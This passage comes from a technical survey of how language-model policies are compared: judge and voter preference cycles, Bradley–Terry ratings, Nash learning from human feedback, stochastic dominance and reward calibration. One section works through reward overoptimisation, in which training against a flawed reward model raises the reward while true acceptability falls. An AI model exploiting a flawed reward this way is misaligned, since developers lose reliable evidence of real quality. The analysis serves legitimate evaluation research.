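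GPT-4-Turbo's much lower rates suggest that today's stronger judges produce fewer cycles, although two judges are too few to establish a trend. The last row of the table also suggests that cycles will persist among responses of similar quality. Choices between an acceptable answer and a severely harmful one should be less affected. This fits Yu's moon-landing test, in which language-model judges nearly always recognised which of two landers had crashed.

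When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, no three of the 20 models still formed a cycle if the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. Only a few cycles appeared when the researchers assigned the order at random. The rankings still depended on the choice of baseline. The researchers ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once, and only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two of these rankings.

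Rankings can change like this without any cycle, because two models' results against a third needn't match their results against each other. The 20% figure is strict, since a single swap between two neighbours disqualifies both. Still, a rank that a developer reports from a single baseline would often change under another reasonable baseline.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) provides the most careful test for cycles in human votes. Xing began with 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons, dropped ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. For each pair, Xing computed the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one model's wins to the other's, with a small correction for sample size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds equal the difference between the two models' ratings, so they must add up to zero around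 any loop of models. Xing split the observed log odds into a part that ratings can reproduce and a remainder, called the cyclic component.

The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares. Because a limited number of votes inevitably produces some cyclic component, Xing simulated 2,000 datasets of the same size from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry ratings. The cyclic component averaged 2.5% in these datasets, and only 0.8% of them would be expected to reach 4.2%. The excess remained when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, but it weakened when ties counted as half a win each (p = 0.06) and was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes.

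Win rates can have a cyclic component without containing a cycle. In the running example, the judge is perfectly consistent and there is no cycle, because B beats both A and C, and C beats A. But the log odds are 0.30 for B over C, 1.39 for C over A and −2.94 for A over B, which add up to −1.26 instead of zero. With the three pairs weighted equally, the cyclic component is 4.9% of the total, slightly more than in the Arena votes. Xing's result is therefore good evidence that one Bradley–Terry rating per model doesn't fully describe the votes, but it doesn't show that voters' preferences form a cycle.

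Xing suggests that voters notice some differences between responses more easily than others, and warns that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern. Ordinary variation in the quality of a model's responses could also produce it, as the running example shows. The misfit is also small. After allowing for sampling noise, Xing estimates that the ratings lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a fair coin toss.

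*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result in an earlier analysis of Arena data. It applied Kendall's test of consistency, which counts three-way cycles, to 244,978 comparisons of 57 models and found no significant inconsistency. The two results are compatible because pairwise log odds can fail to add up even when the majority preferences all fit a single ranking.

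Games can be used to test for cycles without judges. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players talk and vote to expose hidden opponents. One model beat another in a game if its team won and the other's lost. The results across all games contained no cycle. But random samples of 1,000 of these games contained about two cycles on average, compared with 0.047 for samples as large as the full dataset.

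Small samples can therefore produce false cycles. Three equally good policies will appear to form a cycle in a quarter of experiments, if each pair has its own set of comparisons and no pair ties. Small samples can also hide real cycles. With 100 independent comparisons per pair, P, Q and R would show their true cycle only about 60% of the time. A reported cycle means little unless researchers have tested it against sampling noise, as Xing and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did.

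The same project's poker results show a more familiar problem, which is that counting wins ignores their size. Ten models each played 20,000 hands against every other model. Grok 4 won heavily against weak opponents, so it came third in average winnings despite having a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Poker has an objective score, so an inconsistent judge could not have caused this difference.

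### What removes a cycle

If a consistent judge scores every response, giving each policy a single number, such as its mean reward, is enough to remove cycles. Dominance orders also remove them. If, at every quantile, one policy scores at least as high as a second and the second scores at least as high as a third, then the first scores at least as high as the third at every quantile. The same reasoning applies to averages over the worst share of outcomes.

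Where pairwise win rates form a cycle, a dominance order may leave the policies unranked. P's sorted scores are 2, 4 and 9, and Q's are 1, 6 and 8. P's lowest and highest scores are above Q's, but its middle score is below Q's, so neither policy has first-order dominance over the other. The same is true of Q and R, and of R and P. Second-order dominance, which compares averages over the worst outcomes, does rank R above both P and Q. The three policies that scored 1, 2 and 3 on different kinds of prompt tie under dominance because their distributions are identical. The tie is fair as a comparison of overall quality, but it doesn't show which policy is better for which prompts.

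When the judges themselves produce the cycle, no single score respects the majority's preferences, so there are no score distributions to test for dominance. A developer could build a separate outcome distribution for each judge and look for a policy that is better according to all of them, but people who disagree as Condorcet's voters do will rarely agree on a policy either. Asking a judge to score every response separately guarantees an order, but only by ruling out cycles in advance, and the scores may be less reliable than direct comparisons, as they were in Yu's test.

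Another response is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry ratings to all the results. Xu and colleagues recommend this *round-robin* design because it avoids depending on one baseline. With a correction for response length, it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's results and Chatbot Arena's from 95.0% to 96.4%. Ranking 20 models this way takes 190 pairings instead of 19, so they also propose a tournament that needs fewer pairings because it compares each new model with only a few others near its level. Its results are nearly identical.

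Round-robin ratings always produce an order or a tie, but like mean win rates, they depend on which policies are in the pool. Suppose P, Q and R start with equal mean win rates. Adding a second copy of Q gives P another opponent it usually beats and R another opponent it usually loses to. P's mean win rate rises to 51.9%, Q's stays at 50% and R's falls to 48.1%, so P leads although no policy has changed.

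Ratings can also contradict head-to-head results when there is no cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, model A beats models B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks B above A. Daynauth and colleagues tested four rating methods on real votes. Bradley–Terry was the best at keeping sets of three models in the order that the majorities implied, but it did so for only 77% of the sets in the Arena data.

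A more radical approach accepts the cycle and mixes the options. *Nash learning from human feedback* treats alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to win as many comparisons as possible, and looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)].

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the win rate of π against π′. The solution wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. For Condorcet's three responses, the solution gives each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution always gives the same response if and only if that response beats every other by majority. They see mixing responses as an advantage because it stops a model from giving everyone the answer that only some people want.

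They also favour this method because it always chooses a majority winner when one exists, which ordinary reward training may not do. In their example, two of five labellers rank y₁ first, y₂ second and y₃ third, while the other three rank y₃ first, y₁ second and y₂ third. The Nash solution is y₃, which wins every comparison by three votes to two, while a Bradley–Terry reward model favours y₁. But y₁, which nobody ranks last, may well be the better answer if the two labellers who rank y₃ last do so because it would harm them.

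The Nash solution is still based on win rates, so it ignores how bad a loss is. If a developer can choose only among A, U and V, the cycle is symmetrical and the solution uses each policy a third of the time. This mixture causes severe harm in about 13% of its responses, although A and V never cause any.

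## First-order stochastic dominance

The rankings so far depend on choices the evaluator makes, such as the baseline, the pool of rivals or the scale for severity. *First-order stochastic dominance* avoids these choices by ranking one policy above another only when the first scores at least as high as the second at every quantile. It leaves many pairs of policies unranked, and its rankings can still mislead if the scores are poor measures of what people care about.

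### Four equivalent definitions

Let F_X and F_Y be the cumulative distribution functions of the scores of two policies, X and Y. X first-order dominates Y if

F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every score t,

with a strict inequality for at least one t. So wherever we draw the line for a bad response, X has no larger a share of bad responses than Y, and for some lines it has a smaller one.

The strict inequality only rules out identical distributions. Without it, the condition is equivalent to each of these:

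- **Quantiles:** Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every share p.
- **Utility:** for every function u that never decreases as the score rises, the average of u(score) is at least as high for X as for Y, whenever both averages exist.
- **Win rate:** against every baseline whose score is independent of theirs, X's win rate is at least as high as Y's.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses stochastic dominance to compare language models and gives both the cumulative and the quantile forms. The two are equivalent because the quantile Q(p) is the lowest score at which the cumulative distribution F reaches p. If F_X never exceeds F_Y, then F_X cannot reach p at a lower score than F_Y does, so Q_X(p) is at least Q_Y(p). The same reasoning works in reverse.

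To prove the utility form, we draw p uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and give X the score Q_X(p) and Y the score Q_Y(p). This reproduces both outcome distributions, and X's score is always at least as high as Y's. Applying a nondecreasing u preserves this order, so X's average utility is also at least as high. For the converse, we take u to be 1 for scores above t and 0 for the rest. The average of u is then 1 − F(t), so if X's average is at least as high as Y's, F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t).

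The win-rate form follows because a win rate is an average of ranks, and a score's rank never falls as the score rises, so rank is one possible choice of u. For the converse, suppose X's win rate is at least Y's against every baseline, and take a baseline that always scores z. If neither policy ever scores exactly z, their win rates are 1 − F_X(z) and 1 − F_Y(z), so F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z). If ties do occur at a score t, we can apply this result to tie-free values of z just above t and let z approach t.

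*Betting on Bets* (2026) explains that, under the utility form, anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more to less would choose X over Y. Two people may disagree about whether severe harm is slightly worse than a dull answer or a million times worse, but they will both choose X as long as they put the scores in the same order. Under the win-rate form, Y cannot have a higher win rate than X against any independent baseline. Real comparisons usually give both models the same prompt, though, which makes their scores dependent.

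### Applying the order

In the running example, policies B and C each score either 0 or 70. For any t from 0 up to but not including 70, 5% of B's scores and 20% of C's are at or below t. The two cumulative distribution functions are equal at all other values of t, so B dominates C.

Neither A nor B dominates the other. B is more likely to score below 60, since 5% of its scores are 0 and none of A's are below 60. But B is also more likely to score at least 70, since 95% of its scores do and none of A's do. Win rates against constant baselines show the same conflict. A always beats a baseline that always scores 30 and never beats one that always scores 65, while B beats each of them 95% of the time.

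Someone with utility function u prefers B to A if

0.95 × [u(70) − u(60)] > 0.05 × [u(60) − u(0)].

This holds if the step down from a dull answer to severe harm is less than 19 times as large as the step up from a dull answer to a good one. For C against A, it must be less than four times as large. People can reasonably disagree about this ratio, so first-order dominance ranks neither pair. Mean reward ranks both pairs only because the scores 0, 60 and 70 set the ratio at six.

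The dominating policy always has the higher mean, if the means exist, but a higher mean doesn't imply dominance. Applying the same strictly increasing rescaling to every response's score never changes which policy dominates, but it can change which has the higher mean. For example, if every 0 becomes minus one million, B still dominates C, and still neither A nor B dominates the other. Such rescaling doesn't change win rates either, but they rank B above A.

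Errors in the scores can matter more, because dominance in noisy scores doesn't prove dominance in the underlying quality. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that if X dominates Y, it still does after we add independent noise with the same distribution to both. It also shows that if X merely has a higher mean than Y, some kinds of noise make X's noisy scores dominate Y's. For example, if a grader's errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 57 points, B's noisy scores dominate A's even though B causes severe harm and A doesn't. Errors that large would be extreme on a 70-point range, and normally distributed errors could never have this effect here.

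### When dominance comes for free

The usual training objective is average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. Its ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that this solution first-order dominates the starting model when the reward equals the true probability that a response is acceptable.

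The same proof works for the distribution of any reward, accurate or not. On a given prompt, responses with rewards of at least t have an average multiplier at least as high as that of all responses, so their share cannot fall. This is true for every t, which gives dominance on that prompt. The mix of prompts is the same for both policies, so averaging over prompts preserves the inequality.

This kind of training could turn policy C into policy B. Suppose C has a 20% chance of scoring 0 on each prompt. With β = 45, a response that scores 70 gets about 4.7 times the multiplier of one that scores 0, and the failure rate drops to 5%. If C instead fails every time on a fifth of the prompts, the training changes nothing, because C never produces a better response to those prompts for the training to favour.

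Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. The best of n independent samples scores t or less only if all n do, so its cumulative distribution function on a prompt is F(t)ⁿ, which is never above F(t). With C's 20% failure rate on every prompt, picking the better of two samples reduces failures to 4%. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a method that keeps sampling until a response reaches a chosen reward. This also raises the whole distribution, since it removes the responses below that reward.

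We'd therefore expect any successful optimisation to produce a model that dominates the starting model in the training reward. Failing to dominate would be more informative, because a crossing of the two cumulative distributions would show that rewards had fallen in some part of the distribution. This can happen because real training only approximates the ideal solution.

Two methods can both dominate the model they start from without either dominating the other. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a model gives its worst, middle and best responses with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. Best-of-two sampling changes these to 9%, 72% and 19%. Resampling until the response isn't the worst one changes them to 0%, 86% and 14%. Neither method dominates the other because best-of-two sampling gives the best response more often, while resampling eliminates the worst.

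If the reward is inaccurate, its distribution can rise while true quality falls. Gans gives an example with three possible responses, whose true probabilities of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable response gets the highest reward. The table shows what happens as β falls and training optimizes the reward more strongly.

| β | Share of 0.9 response | Share of 0.6 response | Share of 0.4 response | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
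|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.614 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

When policies are compared by reward, each row dominates the one above it. When they are compared by true acceptability, the policy trained with β = 0.05 has a higher mean than the starting model but gives the worst response more than twice as often, so neither dominates the other. When β falls to 0.005, the starting model dominates the trained one.

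A second reward model can reveal some of these problems. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that aligning a policy to one reward model may not improve its reward under another, even if both learned from the same data. Training on the combined output of several reward models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if all the models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to the one that is best under the biased reward. Dominance would be better evidence of real improvement if it held in scores that don't share these errors, such as careful human ratings or checks of what the responses led to.

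### Pooled outcomes and individual prompts

Even with accurate scores, an outcome distribution doesn't show which prompts produced which outcomes. Now suppose policies X and Y face ten equally common prompts, numbered 1 to 10. Y's score on each prompt equals the prompt's number. X scores 10.5 on prompt 1 and half a point less than Y on each of the others.

| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | … | Prompt 10 |
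|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | … | 9.5 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 10 |

X's scores, from worst to best, are 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 10.5, while Y's are 1, 2 and so on up to 10. X is half a point ahead at every quantile, so it dominates Y, even though Y wins on nine of the ten prompts.

This is consistent with the win-rate form of dominance, which assumes independent scores. X wins 55% of the time when X and Y each answer a separately drawn random prompt, but only 10% of the time when they answer the same prompt.

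The difference illustrates *Sklar's theorem*, which Montes, Miranda and colleagues (2015) state in *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting*. By this theorem, the joint distribution of two scores combines their separate distributions with a function called a copula, which describes how the scores depend on each other. Any copula can be combined with any two distributions. We can therefore match X's ten scores with Y's in different ways to give X a win rate of any multiple of 10% from 10% to 100%, without changing either outcome distribution.

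Someone who is equally likely to send any of the ten prompts should choose X, because it gives a better chance of reaching any given score. A developer who wants as few responses as possible below a safety threshold, whichever prompts they come from, should also never prefer Y. But a user who always sends prompt 7 is better off with Y. If each prompt represents a different group of users, switching from Y to X lowers the score by half a point for nine groups and raises it by 9.5 points for the tenth. Pooled dominance treats the groups as interchangeable, which makes sense when choosing for a random user but gives the nine groups that lose no reason to prefer X. A developer who can send different prompts to different models can use X for prompt 1 and Y for the others, which is at least as good as either policy on every prompt.

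Pooling the scores also treats a point as equally important on every prompt. If prompt 1 is a request for poison instructions, and Y supplies them while X refuses, X's single win may well matter more than its nine small losses in style. But if the grader just uses a wider range of scores on prompt 1, the 9.5-point gain may be no more important than any of the losses.

A stricter test is whether X dominates Y on each prompt separately. Passing this test implies pooled dominance, by the same averaging over prompts as before, but the ten-prompt example shows that the converse is false. If the policies sample their responses independently, dominance on every prompt also guarantees X a win rate of at least 50% against Y on each prompt. However, X fails the test if it is worse on even one prompt, and checking for dominance on each prompt requires many samples per prompt.

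### Scores with a different zero for each prompt

Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model raise a further problem for pooling because their zero level is "arbitrary for each prompt" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Suppose two prompts are equally common. Policy D scores 6 on the first and 10 on the second, while policy E scores 2 and 12. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to both policies' scores on the first prompt.

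| Constant added on first prompt | D's scores, worst first | E's scores, worst first | D's lead in mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 10 | 2, 12 | 1 | Incomparable, D has the better worst score |
| 7 | 10, 13 | 9, 12 | 1 | D dominates E |
| 20 | 10, 26 | 12, 22 | 1 | Incomparable, E has the better worst score |

The constant does not change the difference in means or the win rate, but it can create or remove dominance and change which policy has the better worst outcome. It cannot reverse dominance, because the dominating policy must have the higher mean and the difference in means is fixed.

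Requiring pooled dominance to hold for every possible set of constants is as strict as requiring dominance on every prompt. If the constants are far enough apart, scores from different prompts no longer overlap. The pooled distribution then consists of separate blocks, one for each prompt, and X can dominate Y only if it does so within every block. Comparisons within prompts alone therefore cannot justify a weaker kind of pooled dominance. In the ten-prompt example, adding 10 to both scores on prompt 1 makes X and Y incomparable.

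In real reward models these constants aren't random, because one network learns to score all the prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured in *Poolwise* how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts instead of between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings, the between-prompt share was 34% to 64% for six reward models but about zero for the human ratings. On an earlier collection, HelpSteer, it was 45% to 65% for 18 graders and 26% for the human ratings, or roughly 32% to 42% after allowing for noise in the ratings. Asking a judge for absolute scores doesn't avoid the problem, since two Claude models that rated each response directly had shares of 46% to 60% across the two collections. A policy's lowest scores may therefore partly reflect which prompts the grader tends to score low.

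### Calibrating scores prompt by prompt

One remedy is to subtract the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt, which cancels any constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by using reward models to select the top 30% of a pool of HelpSteer responses. With the original scores, the selected responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the reference average lowered this rating for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

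Score differences between prompts evidently contain useful information, even though Bradley–Terry training doesn't require them to. Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' average scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. The experiment selected responses instead of comparing policies, but both tasks rely on comparing scores across prompts. Subtracting the reference model's score can also hide shared failures. If a policy and the reference model both give poison instructions, the policy's adjusted score will be close to zero, the same as if both had answered safely.

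The calibrated reward described earlier is a more thorough remedy. It is a response's rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, so it also removes differences between prompts in how widely scores are spread. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relationship between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. If no two of the reference model's responses tie, a policy dominates that model in pooled ranks when, for every p, at most a share p of the policy's responses are as bad as the reference model's worst share p on the same prompt. The win rate is the average of these ranks, and this test extends the comparison to their whole distribution.

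Ranks still ignore severity, and they are hard to estimate in the tail. With K reference responses to a prompt, Balashankar and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated rank on that prompt is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2K)

of the true one. For the 100 responses per prompt that they used, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.14, which is far too wide to identify the worst 1% of responses. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.01 by this formula would take about 18,400 reference responses for each prompt.

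Reward models can instead learn a common scale from ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to match each prompt's average human rating as well as the differences between its responses. The top 30% of responses chosen by the larger model were rated 0.118 points higher than those chosen by a version trained only on the differences. The differences-only version ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so a benchmark that tests only such rankings would give a higher score to the model that is worse at comparing responses to different prompts.

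*WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that learns one scale for all prompts from users' reactions in real conversations, and reports that its scores are more consistent across prompts than those of conventional reward models. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, however, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models. A simpler option for severe harms is to label each response by whether it crosses a fixed line, such as giving working instructions for a poison. The share of responses that cross the line then doesn't depend on any prompt's zero level.

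## Second-order dominance and Lorenz curves

First-order dominance cannot rank policy A above policy C, even though C causes severe harm in one response out of five, because it ranks one policy above another only when everyone who prefers higher scores would agree. That group includes people who would accept a 20% risk of giving out poison instructions to get a slightly better answer the rest of the time. *Second-order stochastic dominance* requires agreement only from those who are also *risk-averse*, meaning that each extra point is worth no more to them than the point before it. It therefore ranks more pairs of policies, but its rankings depend on how far apart the scores are, and for severe harms that distance is often a guess.

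### Shortfalls and running totals

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, give two equivalent definitions. The first starts from a target score t. A response that scores below t falls short by the difference, and a response that reaches t has no shortfall. If X is a policy's random score, its average shortfall is

S_X(t) = E[max(t − X, 0)].

This equals the area under the cumulative distribution function F_X to the left of t. X second-order dominates Y if

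S_X(t) ≤ S_Y(t) for every target t,

with a strict inequality for at least one t. First-order dominance compares how often two policies miss each target, while second-order dominance compares how much they miss it by on average.

For a target of 60, the average shortfall is 0 for A, 3 for B and 12 for C. For a target of 70, it is 10 for A, 3.5 for B and 14 for C. A has a smaller shortfall than C at both targets, and C does not do better than A at any other target, so A dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the smaller shortfall at 60 and B has the smaller shortfall at 70.

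If the target t is above every possible score, every response falls short, and the average shortfall is t minus the mean score. A dominating policy therefore has a mean at least as high as the other policy's.

The second definition uses the generalised Lorenz curve, which adds up the quantile function from the worst outcome upwards:

GL_X(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q_X(u) du.

The curve starts at 0 and reaches the mean at p = 1. X second-order dominates Y if GL_X(p) ≥ GL_Y(p) for every p, again with a strict inequality somewhere. Dividing GL_X(p) by p gives the tail average, so the condition means that X's average over its worst share p is at least as high as Y's for every p. If we sample the same number of scores from each policy, we can check this by sorting both lists from worst to best and comparing their running totals.

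The two definitions agree because

GL_X(p) = max over t of [pt − S_X(t)].

As t rises, S_X(t) grows at the rate F_X(t). So pt − S_X(t) grows while F_X(t) is below p and shrinks once F_X(t) is above p, which means it is largest at t = Q_X(p). At that target, only the worst share p of outcomes can fall short, and together they contribute pQ_X(p) − GL_X(p) to the average shortfall. Subtracting this from pQ_X(p) leaves GL_X(p). If X's average shortfall is never larger than Y's at any target, then pt − S_X(t) is never smaller than pt − S_Y(t), so X's curve is never below Y's. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that the formula also holds with S_X and GL_X exchanged, S_X(t) = max over p of [pt − GL_X(p)], which gives the converse.

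### What risk-averse people agree on

A risk-averse person's utility function is concave, which means it may keep rising with the score but never gets steeper. X second-order dominates Y exactly when the two distributions differ and every nondecreasing concave utility function has at least as high an average under X as under Y.

To see why, consider someone who wants to reach a target t and is indifferent to anything above it. Their utility is −max(t − score, 0), which is concave, and its average under X is −S_X(t). If every risk-averse person ranks X at least as high as Y, so does this person, whatever the target, so X's shortfall is never larger than Y's. Conversely, we can approximate any nondecreasing concave function as closely as we like by a constant plus positive multiples of these target utilities. If X does at least as well as Y on every target, it also does at least as well on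 any such sum.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, reached the same order by asking when one random outcome is more variable than another with the same mean. They considered four possible answers:

- The second outcome is the first plus noise that averages zero whatever the first turns out to be.
- Every risk-averse person prefers the first outcome.
- The second outcome has more weight in its tails, because probability has moved outwards from the centre without changing the mean.
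- The second outcome has a larger variance.

They proved that the first three answers are equivalent and that the fourth is different. If the means differ, X dominates Y when we can turn X into Y by lowering some scores and then adding noise of this kind. For example, we can turn A into C by lowering every 60 to 56 and then replacing each 56 with a gamble that pays 70 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's mean is also 56, so a risk-averse person wouldn't consider either step an improvement.

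### The running example

The table gives the tail averages of A, B and C.

| Worst share of responses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | 52.5 | 0 |
| 35% | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 63 | 42 |
| 100% (the mean) | 60 | 66.5 | 56 |

B first-order dominates C, which always implies second-order dominance. A also second-order dominates C, because A's generalised Lorenz curve is higher at every p above 0. A's curve is 60p, while C's is 0 up to p = 0.20 and 70(p − 0.20) after that. Win rate gives the opposite ranking, since C beats A 80% of the time.

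A and B remain incomparable because their curves cross. B's curve is 0 up to p = 0.05 and 70(p − 0.05) after that, and it meets A's at p = 0.35, where both equal 21. A has the better tail average for any share smaller than 35%, such as the worst 5%, and B has the better one for any larger share, such as the worst half.

The utility form explains the extra verdict. As before, choosing C over A requires the loss in utility from a dull answer to severe harm to be less than four times the gain from a dull answer to a good one. For a risk-averse person, the loss is at least six times the gain, because it covers 60 points instead of 10 and each of those points is worth at least as much. A risk-averse person therefore never chooses C over A. Choosing B over A only requires the loss to be less than 19 times the gain, which is true for some risk-averse people but not others.

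In the cycle of P, Q and R, the running totals are 3, 8 and 15 for R, 2, 6 and 15 for P, and 1, 7 and 15 for Q. R therefore dominates both P and Q, even though Q beats R in five of nine comparisons. Neither P nor Q dominates the other.

These reversals are possible because a win rate averages ranks against a baseline, and rank need not be a concave function of score, meaning one where each extra point adds no more to the rank than the point before. First-order dominance guarantees at least as high a win rate against any independent baseline. Second-order dominance guarantees this only against independent baselines for which the rank is concave.

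Second-order dominance also breaks the stronger cycle among A, U and V. Both A and V dominate U, which scores 0 in 38% of its responses, even though U beats A 62% of the time. A and V are incomparable because V has a lower worst score but a higher mean.

The second-order test can rank more pairs than the first-order test, but how many more depends on the distributions. Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* describes an application to national incomes in two international datasets. First-order dominance ranked about 75% to 78% of pairs, and second-order dominance ranked about 82% to 84%. Countries often differ greatly in average income, which makes them easy to rank. Two versions of the same language model may have nearly equal means, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often dominance would settle a choice between them.

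### Why subtracting the standard deviation can go wrong

A simpler way to allow for risk is to rank policies by

mean − k × standard deviation

for some positive k. The approach goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of investment portfolios, and it needs only two numbers per policy. But it can rank a policy below another that it dominates.

Suppose a developer improves A so that 1% of its responses score 70 and the rest still score 60. No response has become worse, so the new policy dominates A under both orders. Its mean is 60.1 and its standard deviation is about 0.995. With k = 1, its value is 59.1, lower than A's 60, because unusually high scores increase the standard deviation just as unusually low ones do. A smaller k doesn't fix this in general, because rarer improvements produce the wrong ranking at even smaller values of k.

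*From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) shows when the method is safe. If two policies have equal means, the dominant one never has the larger standard deviation, so the conflict arises only when the means differ. If both distributions are symmetric around their means, any k up to 1 is safe, but this helps little with rare severe harms because they make a distribution lopsided.

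Even with equal means, a smaller standard deviation doesn't imply dominance. Suppose one policy scores 0 in 4% of cases and 62.5 in the rest, while another scores 45 or 75 equally often. Both means are 60. The first policy has the smaller standard deviation, 12.2 against 15, so every positive k favours it, even though it is the only one that causes severe harm. Neither policy second-order dominates the other.

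One repair is to count only deviations below the mean. The *standard semideviation* is

√E[max(mean − X, 0)²],

and Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that mean minus k times this quantity never contradicts second-order dominance for k up to 1. The improved version of A then scores just above 60 with k = 1. With k = 1.01 it would already fall below A, which shows how tight the limit is.

A score that never ranks a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it can still rank the two equally. The same paper compares a gamble that gains or loses 20 with equal probability with another that gains 1,000 with probability 1%, loses 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise pays nothing. Both have a mean of 0 and an average deviation below the mean of 10. Any ranking based only on these two numbers therefore treats the gambles as equal, even though the first dominates the second.

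Tail averages never contradict second-order dominance either, since the order compares all of them. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* lists them as risk measures consistent with it and the standard deviation as inconsistent. A single tail average can still fail to show dominance. For example, B and C tie at 0 over the worst 5% of responses. Another consistent measure is the mean minus *Gini's mean difference*, which is half the average distance between two independently drawn outcomes. This gives 60 for A, 63.2 for B and 44.8 for C. Second-order dominance doesn't rank A against B, but any single number must, so the ranking depends on which number is chosen.

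### How bad is a severe harm?

So far, severe harm has scored 0. Suppose it scores s instead, while the other scores stay the same. B's generalised Lorenz curve then ends at its mean, 66.5 + 0.05s. A is ahead for small p whenever s is below 60. After p = 0.05, B gains on A at a steady rate, so A dominates if and only if it is still level or ahead at p = 1. This requires

66.5 + 0.05s ≤ 60, or s ≤ −130.

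A and B are incomparable when severe harm is scored at −129, but A dominates B when it is scored at −130, even though B's responses are the same in both cases.

This is the same threshold at which A's mean caught up with B's earlier. The two match because, if one policy has the higher quantile function up to some share p and the lower one after that, its lead in the running total first grows and then shrinks, so it dominates exactly when its mean is at least as high. In general, no policy can dominate one that has a higher mean. Second-order dominance therefore cannot rule out the policy with the highest mean in a pool, however terrible its worst responses are. It can guard against rare disasters in that policy only by leaving it unranked against safer ones, where a comparison of means would have ranked it first.

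The result that A dominates C is less sensitive to the scores, but still depends on them. A dominates C as long as severe harm scores 20 or less. But if a good answer scored 76 instead of 70, with severe harm still at 0, C's mean would be 60.8 and A would no longer dominate. If developers report these thresholds with the result, readers can judge whether they accept the scores behind it.

A strictly increasing change of scale always preserves first-order dominance, but it is guaranteed to preserve second-order dominance only if it is also concave. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant or adding the same number to each meets this condition. Moving a good answer from 70 to 76 is not concave, because it makes the points above 60 worth more than the points below it.

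This matters more for language models than for incomes. Money has units that don't depend on anyone's utility, so it makes sense to say that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. Bradley–Terry rewards have no such units. If a dangerous error lowers the reward only about as much as a spelling mistake, as Whitfill and Slocum warned, risk aversion over those rewards does little to make the dangerous error count for more. The developer has to build severity into the scores before testing for dominance.

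Second-order dominance, like first-order dominance, requires scores that are comparable across prompts, and reward-model scores lack a common zero point. In the earlier example with two prompts, policy D scores 6 and 10, while E scores 2 and 12. Their running totals, starting from the lowest score, are 6 and 16 for D and 2 and 14 for E, so D dominates E in the second order, though not in the first. Adding 20 to both policies' scores on the first prompt changes the totals to 10 and 36 for D and 12 and 34 for E, so neither policy dominates the other.

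### From risky outcomes to unequal ones

If each user or group of users has one score, the generalised Lorenz curve can also show how well a policy serves the worst-served share p of them. The mathematics is the same, but the curve then describes inequality between people instead of the risk one person faces.

Economists developed Lorenz curves for this purpose. The *ordinary Lorenz curve* divides the running total by the mean:

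L_X(p) = GL_X(p) / mean of X.

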